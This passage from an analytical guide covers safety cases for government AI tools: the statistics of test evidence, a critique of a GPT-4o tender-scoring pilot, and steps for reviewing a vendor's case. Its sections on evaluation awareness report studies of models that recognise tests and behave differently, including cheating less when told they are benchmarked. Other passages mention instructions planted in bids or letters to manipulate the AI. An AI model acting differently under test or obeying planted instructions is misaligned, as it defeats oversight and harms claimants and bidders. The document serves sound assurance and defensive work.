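| Mechanistic | A study of the model's internal workings as it answers | A vendor that rents the model usually cannot do one |
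| Comparative | Marks for advisers and the assistant on the same questions | The advisers' own record may be poor |
| Expert-driven | A welfare lawyer's view of which mistakes cost claimants most | Experts may share a blind spot |
| Formal methods | A proof that the date-checking program blocks every date missing from its table | A listed date can still belong to the wrong rule |
| Operational or field data | Complaints and late claims during a pilot | Many people never learn why they missed a deadline |
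| Model-based | A simulation of demand for human advisers just before a deadline | The result depends on guesses about how claimants behave |

A vendor should choose kinds of evidence that have different weaknesses. Officers' marks and a welfare lawyer's opinion might both miss a fault that affects people who write in broken English, but a pilot in a district with many recent immigrants might find it.

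### How much a clean test proves

Suppose officers mark 1,000 representative answers and find none harmful. If the true rate of harmful answers is *p* and the answers are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>1,000</sup>. That chance is about 5% when *p* is 0.3%, and lower when *p* is higher. The department can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. In general, the 95% upper bound after *n* tests with no harmful answers is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

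If the assistant answers two million questions a year, a rate of 0.3% means 6,000 harmful answers. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, or fewer than 20 harmful answers a year, the vendor needs about 300,000 tests with no harmful answers. Marking them at two minutes each would take one officer 10,000 hours, or around six years.

One harmful answer among the 300,000 would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 100,000. The vendor could correct the fault but would then need to test the model on new questions, because passing the same test after studying the mistakes proves little. Markers can also miss harmful answers. If they overlook one in five, 1,000 apparently clean answers support a bound of nearly 0.4% rather than 0.3%.

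The calculation depends on the test questions resembling the real ones. Suppose one real question in ten comes from people whose English is poor, and the test contains no questions from them. The assistant could mislead these people 5% of the time and still get a perfect score. Among two million real questions, that would be 10,000 harmful answers, more than the upper bound calculated for all users. Adding another 100,000 test questions from the same source would not reveal the problem. The vendor would have to find out who uses the service and sample questions from each group.

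Independence can fail as well. If all 1,000 questions concern the same 20 guidance pages, the test says little about the other pages.

Hostile users invalidate the calculation because they do not choose their questions at random. If only one wording in a million makes the assistant pass on a fraudster's phone number, hundreds of thousands of random tests would probably miss it. A fraudster would search for that wording, perhaps with another AI model's help, and put it in every letter once he found it. The failure rate for his letters could then be close to 100%. For this hazard, the vendor should report how hard skilled people tried to break the system and how far they got. Clymer and colleagues measure hours of effort for that reason.

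### Models that recognise a test

Even a representative test can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. They assembled 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked the models which came from tests. The models rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

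These scores show what a model can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound, and did not measure whether models consider whether they are being tested without being prompted to, or whether this changes their behaviour. They still conclude that a safety case based on an easily recognised test must allow that the model might behave differently in use.

A model's answers do not reliably show whether it has noticed that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models whose internal workings are open to researchers. Signals inside every model distinguished test questions from real conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no hint that it suspected a test, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which answers contained one. The paper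 also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one leading model's behaviour. The model had said so often that it was in a test that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

Researchers disagree about how much this recognition changes what models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real-world situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

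A newer model gave a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. peralice calls the work, which took a few days and covered one task, very tentative, but Anthropic's own examination of its models is consistent with the result. cheema notes that suspicion of a test shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

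Test results can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is in use, so a vendor cannot correct for the error by assuming that it always runs one way. More tests of the same kind will not help, because even 300,000 clean answers to questions that the model recognised as a test would only show how it behaves in tests. Real claimants' questions, with their spelling mistakes left in, are better than questions a tester has made up. Better still, the department could run a pilot and have officers mark a random sample of the answers that claimants receive.

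### Assumptions and remaining risk

The vendor ends each part of the case by listing its assumptions. For deadline advice, the vendor would assume, among other things, that staff correct the guidance pages promptly, that the test questions resemble real ones and that the model behaves in use as it did in the tests. Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their formula and admit that some are false. They argue that a developer can still choose its figures so that any error overstates the risk.

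Some safety cases depend more on their assumptions than they appear to. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues argued that their model would behave in use as it did in tests, partly because language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A vendor that used this argument for a model released in late 2026 would need to show that it still held. Goemans and colleagues assume several claims of completeness without evidence, such as the claim that they have identified every way of underestimating a model's ability. They also treat each claim as either true or false, though they suggest attaching probabilities, which a reviewer would then have to combine.

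The owner of each hazard decides whether to accept the risk that remains. In the log, the program that blocks phone numbers does not stop the assistant from describing a scam as genuine because of something written in a letter. The head of fraud prevention could accept that risk, or ask the vendor to stop the assistant from ever saying that a letter is genuine. Claimants would then have to telephone to find out whether a letter is real.

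### The objection that AI cases start too late

Feakins and colleagues at York think that researchers on advanced AI use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. They compare AI models with aircraft engines, which manufacturers consider safe because of decisions made throughout the design, although they also test how an engine copes with a bird strike. But in AI safety cases, developers mostly argue that a finished model is safe because they have looked for dangerous behaviour and not found it. The York team wants these cases to cover earlier decisions too, such as whether to remove material about weapons from the training data, or whether to adopt a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to follow.

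They also find steps missing from the arguments. In the cyber template, the claim about new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence: the developer's monitoring, its procedure for revising the case and its plan for taking the model offline. This evidence shows that the risk is acceptable only if the developer would notice a new attack and stop it before it did serious harm, a step the diagram leaves out. Goemans and colleagues do list two defeaters that bear on this step: harm could come faster than anyone could react, and companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. If they had written out the step, a reader could see at once that these doubts undermine it.

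The best reply to the complaint about timing is that developers often do not know what a model can do until they have trained it. Lee and colleagues describe a model's capabilities as "discovered after training". Unlike an aircraft engineer, who can design for bird strikes because they are a known hazard, a developer cannot design out an ability that nobody has predicted. Developers therefore have to test the finished model, and an honest safety case has to rely heavily on those tests.

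The reply is weaker for dangers that developers already know about. Once they know that one model can help with weapons, they can filter the training data for the next. The York team accept that there is too much data for filtering to remove such knowledge completely. They suggest training the model to refuse, adding further safeguards and having a named person accept the remaining risk.

The reply hardly helps the benefits vendor, which builds its assistant on an existing model and so can test the model first and design around the faults it finds. Hazards should have prompted the decisions to quote guidance word for word, to check every date and to keep the assistant away from the claims database. If the first entry in the vendor's hazard log dates from the week before the bid was due, the official has good reason to ask which of those decisions the log influenced.

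## A safety case for an AI reviewer of government tenders

The benefits assistant is invented, but Lee and colleagues also wrote a safety case for a real government pilot in which a language model scores suppliers' bids for contracts. They conclude that the government can safely adopt the tool. A welfare department could use such a tool to help it choose a language model like the benefits assistant.

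Bidders have reason to care how good that safety case is. *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (Robles, 2026) reports on a lawsuit in which a company alleges that the US Army used AI inappropriately to award a contract. It also reports that the Pentagon increasingly uses AI in "high-impact" bid evaluations. No federal acquisition rule governs how agencies use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

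### The pilot

Traditionally, two officials score each bid separately against criteria such as compliance, value for money and risk. If their scores differ, they discuss the bid or a third person decides. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, replaces one official. It reads the bid, the policy documents and the scoring guide, then gives scores and written reasons, which are also meant to help the remaining official.

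The team chose not to train the system on past tenders because it might have learned to copy officials' habits. Close agreement with officials would then have been weak evidence about the system's own judgement.

Agreement matters here because no rule settles whether a bid deserves four out of five for value for money. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the same CSIRO group, explains why correct answers are hard to get. A supplier's fraud or poor compliance may come to light only years after the award, and nobody learns how the losing bidders would have performed. A panel of experts could reach a reliable judgement by spending hours on each document, but no organisation could afford that for every submission. Some organisations also resist measuring their reviewers' accuracy.

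Lee and colleagues therefore chose a marginal claim, which needs no correct scores.

### The case as written

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Top claim | On relevant measures, the process with AI is no less safe, fair or reliable than the earlier one with only humans |
| Comparative argument | A human and the AI were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, against 3.0% for two humans |
| Threshold argument | Inconsistency stays within a tolerance of 5%, with 95% confidence |
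| Evidence | Both kinds of pair's assessments of 200 synthetic tenders, a statistical report, summaries of expert reviews, and the trial's protocol and scripts |

The case contains no argument that two human reviewers are a good enough standard. Lee and colleagues thought this argument unnecessary because procurement policy already accepts two human reviewers, though they criticise other studies for not examining the baseline. Chen and colleagues concede that organisations often accept an existing process because it has not failed badly or because they have nothing better, and that organisations rarely measure the biases of that process.

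The claim is also much broader than the results. Lee and colleagues define risk along nine dimensions, including security, fairness, privacy and cost. The trial team measured agreement between reviewers, differences in fairness and the quality of the written reasons, but the case gives figures only for inconsistency, so readers cannot check the "no less fair" part of the claim.

### What counts as inconsistent

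Lee and colleagues never define inconsistency. The 2.8% rate cannot be a simple share of the 200 tenders, because 2.8% of 200 is 5.6, which is not a whole number. They call the human figure an average, so both rates may be averages over several criteria or rounds of scoring.

The definition of inconsistency could decide the result of the trial. In a similar case that Chen and colleagues describe, reviewers score applications from 1 to 5, and a third reviewer steps in if the two weighted scores differ by more than a set amount, such as one point. With a one-point threshold, an AI that gave every bid a 3 without reading it would never be inconsistent with a colleague whose scores all fell between 2 and 4. A buyer should ask how such an AI would have done in the trial.

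### Testing whether the AI is no worse

The standard way to support a claim of "no worse" is a non-inferiority test. Before the trial, the tester sets a margin, which is how much worse the new process could be and still be acceptable. After the trial, she calculates the difference between the two processes and the range of true differences consistent with the data. The new process passes only if the worst value in that range is within the margin. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a trial of ten tenders would rarely detect one.

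If the two rates came from separate samples of 200 tenders, the AI pair's advantage of 0.2 percentage points would have a 95% interval from about 3.5 points in its favour to 3.1 points against it. The "slightly better" result could easily be chance, and the data would be compatible with an AI pair that is inconsistent twice as often as two humans.

Both pairs scored the same tenders, so comparing their results tender by tender could be more precise. Suppose the humans were inconsistent on six tenders and the AI pair on five. If four of those tenders were the same for both pairs, the interval would be about half as wide as if there were no overlap. If the rates count individual scores rather than whole tenders, the sample is also larger than 200, though errors in scores for the same bid tend to occur together. A buyer would need the detailed results to work this out, and should ask for them,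 since the trial dataset is part of the listed evidence.

The 5% tolerance is harder to defend. Lee and colleagues say the difference between the two processes must not exceed 5%, but they give that difference as −0.2% in one place and 2.8% in another. The 2.8% is the AI pair's own rate, so the tolerance could be read as a limit on either the difference or that rate, which would require different tests.

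If 5% is a ceiling on the AI pair's own rate, the result is borderline. The exact 95% upper bound would be about 5.2% if five out of 200 tenders were inconsistent, and about 5.8% if six were. On a simple count, the trial would not show with 95% confidence in either case that the rate was below 5%.

If the 5% is a margin on the difference, the AI pair passes, because 3.1 points is less than 5. But an AI pair that was inconsistent 8.0% of the time would also pass, and few officials would call more than two and a half times the human rate "no worse". The safety case gives no reason for choosing 5%.

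A margin of one percentage point would be easier to justify, but the trial fails it on the calculation above. To have an 80% chance of passing, the agency would need a much bigger trial, with about 4,600 tenders per process if both had a true rate of 3%. About 940 tenders would be enough if both pairs scored the same ones and four-fifths of the tenders that caused trouble for one pair also did so for the other.

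### Mistakes that both reviewers make

Even a very large trial of this kind would show only how often reviewers agree. Two reviewers could both give top marks to a benefits assistant because the bid includes an impressive score on a general test, without noticing that the vendor never tested the assistant on the department's own rules.

Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, used the same model, GPT-4o, to sort 1,200 parliamentary questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics under eight different setups. On 191 questions, GPT-4o chose the same topic under all eight setups, but human coders had chosen another. The humans may have been wrong about some of these, since a question can touch on several topics. But the agreement across setups is weak evidence that the model was right, because results from a single model are not independent.

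The pilot keeps one human reviewer, which is a real protection, but the agency needs to know whether a human and GPT-4o share mistakes more often than two humans do. Inconsistency rates do not measure this. Chen and colleagues suggest reserving scarce expert checks for critical cases in which the human and the AI disagree. This saves expert time but would miss any mistake the two reviewers shared, so the agency should also send experts a random sample of the bids on which the reviewers agreed.

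Yorke also ran one setup five times without changing anything, and two runs differed on 2.78% of questions on average. That is nearly as high as the inconsistency rate in the tender pilot, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Chen and colleagues had their AI score each application ten times and found the results stable. However, they found that a human and the AI generally agreed less than two humans did, and that the disagreements were concentrated in certain criteria. This is the opposite of the pilot's result, in a very similar setting, and a vendor relying on the pilot should have to explain the difference.

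### Bias between bidders

A small bias can change who wins without making the reviewers look inconsistent. Suppose the AI adds 0.2 points to every large company's score on a five-point scale, and the final score is the average of the two reviewers' scores. That shift would rarely trigger a third review, but a small firm that should have beaten a large one by less than 0.1 points would lose. Chen and colleagues saw early signs of a similar problem, with the AI's scores shifting mildly in a way that might favour large vendors where the criteria reward capacity.

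The AI may also respond to how a bid is written. For *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for 500 candidates and nine of those models score them. The scoring models tended to prefer letters from the same models, and they marked down letters from small models that people can run free on a laptop. In the worst combination, about two out of 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letter, even though the scoring models were also given the CVs.

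Tenders contain prices, certificates and delivery plans, so style may matter less than it does in a cover letter. Human officials like polished prose too. A fair trial would give both pairs the same bid written in several styles and compare how much their scores changed.

### Instructions planted in bids

A bidder could hide instructions for the AI to award full marks, as in the scam letter. The old process does not have this weakness, and a trial on ordinary tenders would not reveal it. Chen and colleagues list planted instructions among the new dangers of an AI reviewer, but their method assumes that the AI brings no new kind of risk that overwhelms the existing safeguards. Somebody has to show that this assumption is true for tenders.

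The remaining official could be an effective safeguard if she scores each bid before she sees the AI's score, because an inflated score would then stand out. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a CSIRO document-evaluation tool that enforces this order. The pilot's reviewers also worked independently, but the safety case does not require independence in everyday use. An official with 40 bids to read by Friday might well start from the AI's reasons. Inconsistency would then fall, which would make the safety case look stronger even though its main safeguard was failing.

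### Synthetic tenders and the limits the authors admit

The trial team used past scoring guides to prepare its 200 tenders. Bids made to fit a guide may be easier to score than real ones, where a supplier can bury an awkward condition on page 140. Zhang and colleagues warn that AI tools often misread specialised documents and struggle with tables and diagrams. If the synthetic tenders were mostly clean text, both pairs would have had an easier job than usual, and this might have helped the AI more than the humans.

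Synthetic tenders have one advantage that the safety case doesn't use. Their writers can plant a known fault, such as an expired insurance certificate, and see who catches it, so this part of the work has a correct answer to check against.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their general method. AI evaluations lack common standards, which makes results hard to reproduce. Keeping a case up to date requires tools that do not yet exist at scale, and countries differ in what they ask for. The method also accepts test results without examining how testers produced them. None of the limits they list concerns the tender trial's size, its synthetic bids or its undefined measure. They recommend monitoring agreement and fairness after adoption. The fairness checks could reveal a bias between bidders, but monitoring agreement, like the trial, would miss shared mistakes.

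### A corrected claim

The trial supports only the claim that a human working with GPT-4o was about as consistent as two humans on 200 synthetic tenders. Justifying the system's use would require a claim about the quality of the scores. The limits below are invented.

> During 2027, one trained official and release 2.1 of the AI reviewer will use a five-point scale to score bids for office software contracts worth less than $1 million. On average, their final scores will be no more than 0.1 points further from an expert panel's scores than those given by two trained officials. The same limit applies to small firms' bids alone. The claim holds as long as the official records her scores before seeing the AI's, and another official reviews every bid on which the official's and the AI's scores differ by more than half a point.

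The panel can be wrong too, but three experts with plenty of time are a better standard than one busy colleague. Measuring the distance between scores also gives more information per bid than counting the bids with inconsistent scores. If the two processes are equally good, and the gap between their errors typically varies by half a point from bid to bid, about 200 bids would give an 80% chance of confirming the limit. Checking small firms separately would take about 200 of their bids and 200 from larger companies. At five hours per expert per bid, the panel would need 6,000 hours for those 400 bids, or more than three years of one person's time. That is too much for a single agency buying a small tool, but a central purchasing body could do it once for all agencies.

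To support the claim, the vendor and the agency would need:

- a written reason for the 0.1-point margin, dated before the trial;
- real bids from past competitions, with the suppliers' names removed, which both pairs and the panel score afresh;
- bid-by-bid results, including how often both members of a pair made the same mistake;
- the average amount by which each process scores small, large and first-time suppliers above or below the panel;
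- scores for the same bids rewritten by different people and AI tools;
- synthetic bids with planted faults, and the share that each pair missed;
- a report from skilled testers, paid for success, who tried to raise a bid's score with hidden or visible instructions;
- repeat runs on the exact model the agency will use, since results for GPT-4o would not carry over to a newer one, with a count of how often the winning bidder changed;
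- system records showing that officials scored bids before opening the AI's assessment, and how often they changed their scores afterwards.

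## Reviewing a vendor's safety case

Suppose the vendor submits its safety case for the benefits assistant as a 90-page report with a folder of test results. A reviewer who is independent of the vendor and has enough access to check the safety case's claims must advise the department whether to believe it. She should work through the review in order, because a fault found early can make the later steps pointless.

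### Check that the case covers the system on offer

The reviewer first checks whether the contract, the safety case and the vendor's tests all cover the same system. She compares the release number, the version of the rented model, the vendor's written instructions, the connected tools, the users and the languages across all three. She also asks to see the settings of the running service, because the documents could agree and still be wrong.

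A safety case can fail because the vendor uses evidence about one system to support a claim about another, and the signs of this often look trivial. For example, the cover might name release 3.2 while the test report in the appendix names release 3.0. The case might refer to "the latest model", which may be a different model next month, or mention only English when the contract also covers questions in Polish.

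A safety case may also offer arguments and evidence without a clear top claim. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, tells its inspectors to be cautious with such cases and says it might not be appropriate to assess them until the claim is clear. The department can likewise send such a case back to the vendor before reviewing the test results.

ONR also expects a case to describe the plant as it is now, including changes in how people run it. If the department has halved its team of telephone advisers since the pilot, the handover to a human may no longer work as the case describes, even though the software has not changed.

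### Restate the argument in plain steps

The reviewer then writes out the argument in her own words, on one page and without the vendor's diagrams. For the claim about deadlines, she might arrive at five statements:

1. The department's guidance pages are correct and up to date.
2. The assistant finds the passage that answers the question, or recognises that there isn't one.
3. It asks about any circumstances that would change the answer, such as a new partner.
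4. The test questions resemble real ones, and the officers marked the answers reliably.
5. The assistant behaves in service as it did in the tests.

The argument depends on all five. Before she criticises the case, she sends the list to the vendor and asks whether it is fair. If the vendor objects, either she has misread the case or the case is ambiguous.

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar et al., 2025) describes the review method in the standard for Goal Structuring Notation diagrams. Reviewers first make sure they understand the argument, then look for structural faults such as circular reasoning, then check that the wording is complete and unambiguous, and only then challenge the argument itself. Each stage is harder than the one before. Reviewers who have to find the argument in hundreds of pages may never reach the last stage and may comment on the presentation instead.

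A case fails this step if the reviewer has to guess at a link. It also fails if the reasoning is circular. For example, section 4 of the report might treat wrong advice as under control because it is marked as closed in the hazard log, when the reason recorded there for closing it is section 4. Kelly, the York safety engineer, warned about a similar problem, and the Military Aviation Authority repeats the warning in its manual. In that case, a diagram states that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and refers the reader to the hazard log, where the entries are much less clear-cut.

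### Search for defeaters

The reviewer now looks for defeaters, or specific reasons for doubt. The notation standard distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a supported argument against a claim. One example is that telephone advisers have already spoken to ten people whom the assistant misled during the pilot. An undercutting defeater is a fact that weakens the support for a claim without showing the claim is false. The table gives one invented defeater for each of the five statements.

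| Statement | Possible defeater | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The guidance is up to date | Two pages still gave last year's deadlines in May | Check every page against the regulations |
| The assistant finds the right passage | Many claimants use a benefit's old name, which the search tool does not recognise | Run 200 questions that use old names |
| It asks about circumstances | It asks about partners but not about a recent stay in hospital | Have a welfare lawyer list the circumstances that matter, then test each one |
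| The marks are reliable | Officers saw the vendor's suggested mark before giving their own | Have other officers re-mark a sample without seeing any earlier marks |
| It behaves in service as in tests | The vendor changed the search tool after the tests | Repeat the tests on the running service |

People find it hard to answer "can you see anything wrong with this?" They may find it easier to imagine that 2,000 claimants have missed a deadline because of the assistant, and to write down how it happened. An engineer and a telephone adviser will probably give different answers, so the reviewer should ask both. She should also check the developer's system card for problems and ask the vendor's other customers what has gone wrong.

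The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a safety case to identify potential weaknesses clearly, for instance in its summary or main conclusions. If the summary lists none, or only doubts that the vendor has fully answered, the vendor probably stopped looking too soon. Another bad sign is a promise in place of a result, such as "staff will receive training" in response to the defeater that staff may overlook errors.

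### What friendly reviewers missed on the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel reached a pipe carrying very hot air. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) examined the wider causes. The aircraft's makers had finished a safety case for it the year before the fire. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

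The Military Aviation Authority's account shows that the safety case contained errors about the part of the aircraft where the fire started. It stated that the hot pipe was used only during engine start, but crews routinely used it throughout a flight. It relied on a fire detection and suppression system in that compartment, but the compartment had none. It treated the pipe's insulation as a safeguard, although the insulation had gaps and some sections of the pipe were bare. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although the fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in the late 1980s.

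A mechanic could have corrected several of these statements in an afternoon, but the organisations involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, and thought they were only writing down what they already knew. The benefits vendor might reason the same way if 40 other public bodies had used its assistant for two years without a serious complaint. That record would be weak evidence, because people who miss a deadline often never learn why, and so may not complain.

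Independent scrutiny of the Nimrod case also failed. Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to check the process and neglect the substance. He cited a former railway inspector who had complained to the Ladbroke Grove rail crash inquiry that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

A reviewer who shares the vendor's assumption will probably miss the same faults. The department should therefore give at least one reviewer the job of showing that the assistant is unsafe, and judge her work by the faults she finds. Kelly thought safety case regimes often lacked people skilled enough to challenge a case, and that a strong case would survive the challenge.

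In an adversarial review, a reviewer rewarded for finding faults may produce 100 trivial ones. Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases that gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and the same criticism can apply to reviews. The reviewer should rank her objections by how serious the consequences for claimants would be if each were correct.

### Trace claims to the raw evidence

Suppose the vendor reports in its safety case that officers marked 3,000 answers about deadlines and found none misleading. To check this, the reviewer needs the questions as claimants typed them, the assistant's full answers and each officer's marks. The Ministry of Defence expects its projects to preserve important safety information in a traceable way, and a vendor that needs three weeks to find the marks has not kept them traceable.

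A reviewer cannot check every piece of evidence in a safety case, so she has to choose which pieces to check. If a case cites 100 pieces of evidence and ten do not support their claims, a random sample of 20 has about a 90% chance of including at least one of the ten. If only one piece is faulty, the chance of including it is 20%. She should therefore start with the evidence that most of the argument depends on, then add some at random so that the vendor cannot predict what she will check.

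A safety case that fails at this step usually contains figures that do not match. The folder might contain 3,140 questions, and the vendor might explain in a footnote that it set aside 140 as "ambiguous". Claimants probably left something important out of those 140, which would make them the questions the assistant was most likely to get wrong. If the assistant gave a misleading answer to even one of them, the test would no longer support a limit of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

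The reviewer should also check the hazard log for missing entries. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* tells project teams to close and mark hazards that no longer apply, and never to delete them. If the vendor's log numbers its hazards 1 to 40 but has no hazard 17, the reviewer should ask the vendor what that hazard was.

Some evidence is not written down. A reviewer who sat with a telephone adviser for an hour would see whether the assistant's handovers include enough information for the adviser to help.

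### Test the assumptions

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation wants a safety case to identify its key assumptions, the basis for each, and how sensitive the case is to them. The reviewer can test sensitivity by changing an assumption and recalculating the result.

Suppose the vendor assumes that staff correct the guidance on the day a rule changes. Claimants ask 200,000 deadline questions a year, and 10,000 of these, or about 27 a day, concern one benefit. If that benefit's deadline moves forward, and both the guidance page and the date-checking program's table stay out of date for two weeks, the assistant could mislead about 380 people. The agreed limit is about 200 a year. Reviewers can check the website's editing history to see how long corrections have taken. If two weeks is typical, the safety case fails however good the model is.

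Bad assumptions are often written as facts. A vendor may write that "guidance is kept up to date" without saying who updates it, by when, or whether they have done so in the past. The Nimrod's figure for fuel leaks was also a bad assumption, and the aircraft's own service records contradicted it. A vendor may also assume something that only the department can deliver, without having asked anyone there.

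Overly cautious estimates can also mislead. ONR asks for enough conservatism to offset uncertainty but warns against undue pessimism. If the vendor has made every estimate as pessimistic as possible, the official cannot tell which risk she most needs to spend money on.

### How doubt adds up

By this stage the reviewer may feel 95% sure of each of the five statements, but the argument holds only if all of them are true. If her doubts are independent, the chance of that is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

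The doubts may well be related. If no two of the five statements could be false at once, the doubts would add up to 25%, leaving her 75% sure of the whole argument. If a single cause were behind all the doubts, so that the statements were either all true or all false, she would be 95% sure. If she doesn't know how the doubts are related, she can say only that her confidence should be between 75% and 95%.

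A safety argument is less likely to hold when it depends on more claims. If it needs 20 independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 36%. To be 95% sure of an argument with five independent claims, a reviewer would need to be about 99% sure of each.

These figures measure confidence in the argument, not the chance that the assistant is safe. The assistant could stay within its limit even if one guidance page was wrong, provided few people asked about that benefit. Confidence also rises when a case offers alternatives. If either of two safeguards would be enough alone, and she is 90% sure of each, she can be 99% sure that at least one works, as long as the safeguards don't share a weakness.

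Some researchers have tried to formalize this reasoning by calculating confidence in the top claim from estimates for the claims below it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett and colleagues applied an existing method to an argument that a model could not help much with cyberattacks. They found it hard to quantify confidence, though the attempt could improve the safety case. They also proposed using language models as a panel of experts to produce the estimates, which would make the process easier to repeat but would not show that the estimates were right.

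In 2017, two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, reviewed techniques for quantifying confidence in a safety argument and found little evidence that any of them gave trustworthy results. Proponents usually offered an example in which their technique produced a plausible number, rather than a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. Graydon and Holloway showed that the techniques could also produce implausible numbers, and they wanted more validation before anyone relied on one to approve a critical system.

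An overall confidence score can hide a weak claim. As a crude example, averaging the confidence in four claims at 99% and one at 10% gives 81%, which sounds respectable, although the argument almost certainly fails. The department would do better to use rough numbers to find the weakest claim than to set a pass mark for the overall score.

### Record a decision with conditions

The reviewer can recommend that the department accept the case, accept it with conditions or send it back. The accountable official then decides. If the main doubt concerns the 140 excluded questions and slow corrections to the guidance, her record might set these conditions:

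- Before launch, two benefits officers mark the answers to the excluded questions. If they find a misleading one, the vendor corrects the fault and runs a new test.
- Until the end of June, the assistant answers questions about only the three benefits whose rules change least often.
- The head of guidance corrects a page on the day a rule takes effect, or switches off the assistant's answers about that benefit until she has.

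A person can check each condition, and two of them specify what happens if the check fails. The record should also list any unanswered defeaters and the views of any reviewers who disagreed.

A vague approval condition is a sign of a failed review. "Approved subject to resolution of outstanding comments" lets the service start with the comments still outstanding. The Nimrod safety case was approved in much the same way. The contractor's reports had left more than 30% of the hazards unclassified and 40% open, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave says the people responsible signed the case off during a PowerPoint session.

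### Whether writing a case encourages wishful thinking

A reviewer can correct a one-sided safety case only if she can find the evidence its writer overlooked. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases make such oversights more likely. Because of confirmation bias, people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and give less weight to evidence that it isn't. Leveson proposed that engineers try to show how the system could be unsafe instead. Buhl and colleagues count her among several critics who think safety cases can give false assurance.

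Most assurance researchers accept that the danger is real but want to keep safety cases. As one remedy, Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid suggested arguing that "the risks are controlled", rather than that the system is safe, and pointing out where more work is needed. Haddon-Cave, who called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, wanted to rename them "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues report that authorities including the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. The notation standard now lets reviewers draw defeaters in the diagram beside the claims they challenge.

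These remedies work only if somebody wants to find contrary evidence. Renaming the Nimrod's safety case, for example, would not by itself have made its writers talk to the mechanics.

Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar objection to safety cases from AI developers in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He expects that writing one would harm researchers' reasoning because they would have to argue that a model is safe. He thinks the harm would be worse because a company without a good case would very likely carry on anyway, and would press its researchers to make the case look good. He prefers a risk report, which sets out the strongest evidence on both sides and need not reach a verdict.

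Greenblatt discusses the strongest counterargument to his view, which concerns the burden of proof. When evidence is scarce, a lack of proof that a system is dangerous sounds like permission to proceed, whereas a company's inability to show that it is safe sounds like a reason to stop. He agrees that developers should bear the burden, but he expects them to respond with bad safety cases and doubts that pointing out the flaws would provoke strong action. He would include a safety case within the risk report for others to criticise.

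Feakins and colleagues at York reply that Greenblatt is actually criticizing "paper safety", the practice of writing a document to confirm what its authors have already decided. They say a properly done safety case brings together evidence about risk throughout development, which is close to what he wants. They answer his complaint about method but barely address his complaint about incentives.

A government buyer has more leverage over the vendor's incentives than the public Greenblatt has in mind, because it can refuse to buy. The vendor could then lose a contract over a bad safety case. But the prospect of a contract also gives the vendor a strong motive to persuade the department, which therefore still needs its adversarial reviewer.

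Anthropic's experience offers some evidence that writing a safety case can reveal problems. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the company's pilot report on possible sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. The work took about six months and involved asking hundreds of people what would happen if the model misbehaved. The team found that a file permissions problem nobody had been tracking mattered to two or three of the nine routes to catastrophe it examined. It also dropped its plan to offer three separate arguments, because the first, that the model was not capable enough to do serious harm, had become doubtful.

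Bowman was describing the work of his own company, Anthropic. He calls the document both a safety case and a risk report, and Anthropic published it as a risk report, so Greenblatt could cite it in support of his proposal. Anthropic published the document months after releasing the model, too late to inform the release decision.

### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Finding a faulty file permission, or a missing valve on an oil platform, does not show that accidents have become rarer. Buhl and colleagues concede that evidence on that question is scarce, and a simple calculation shows why.

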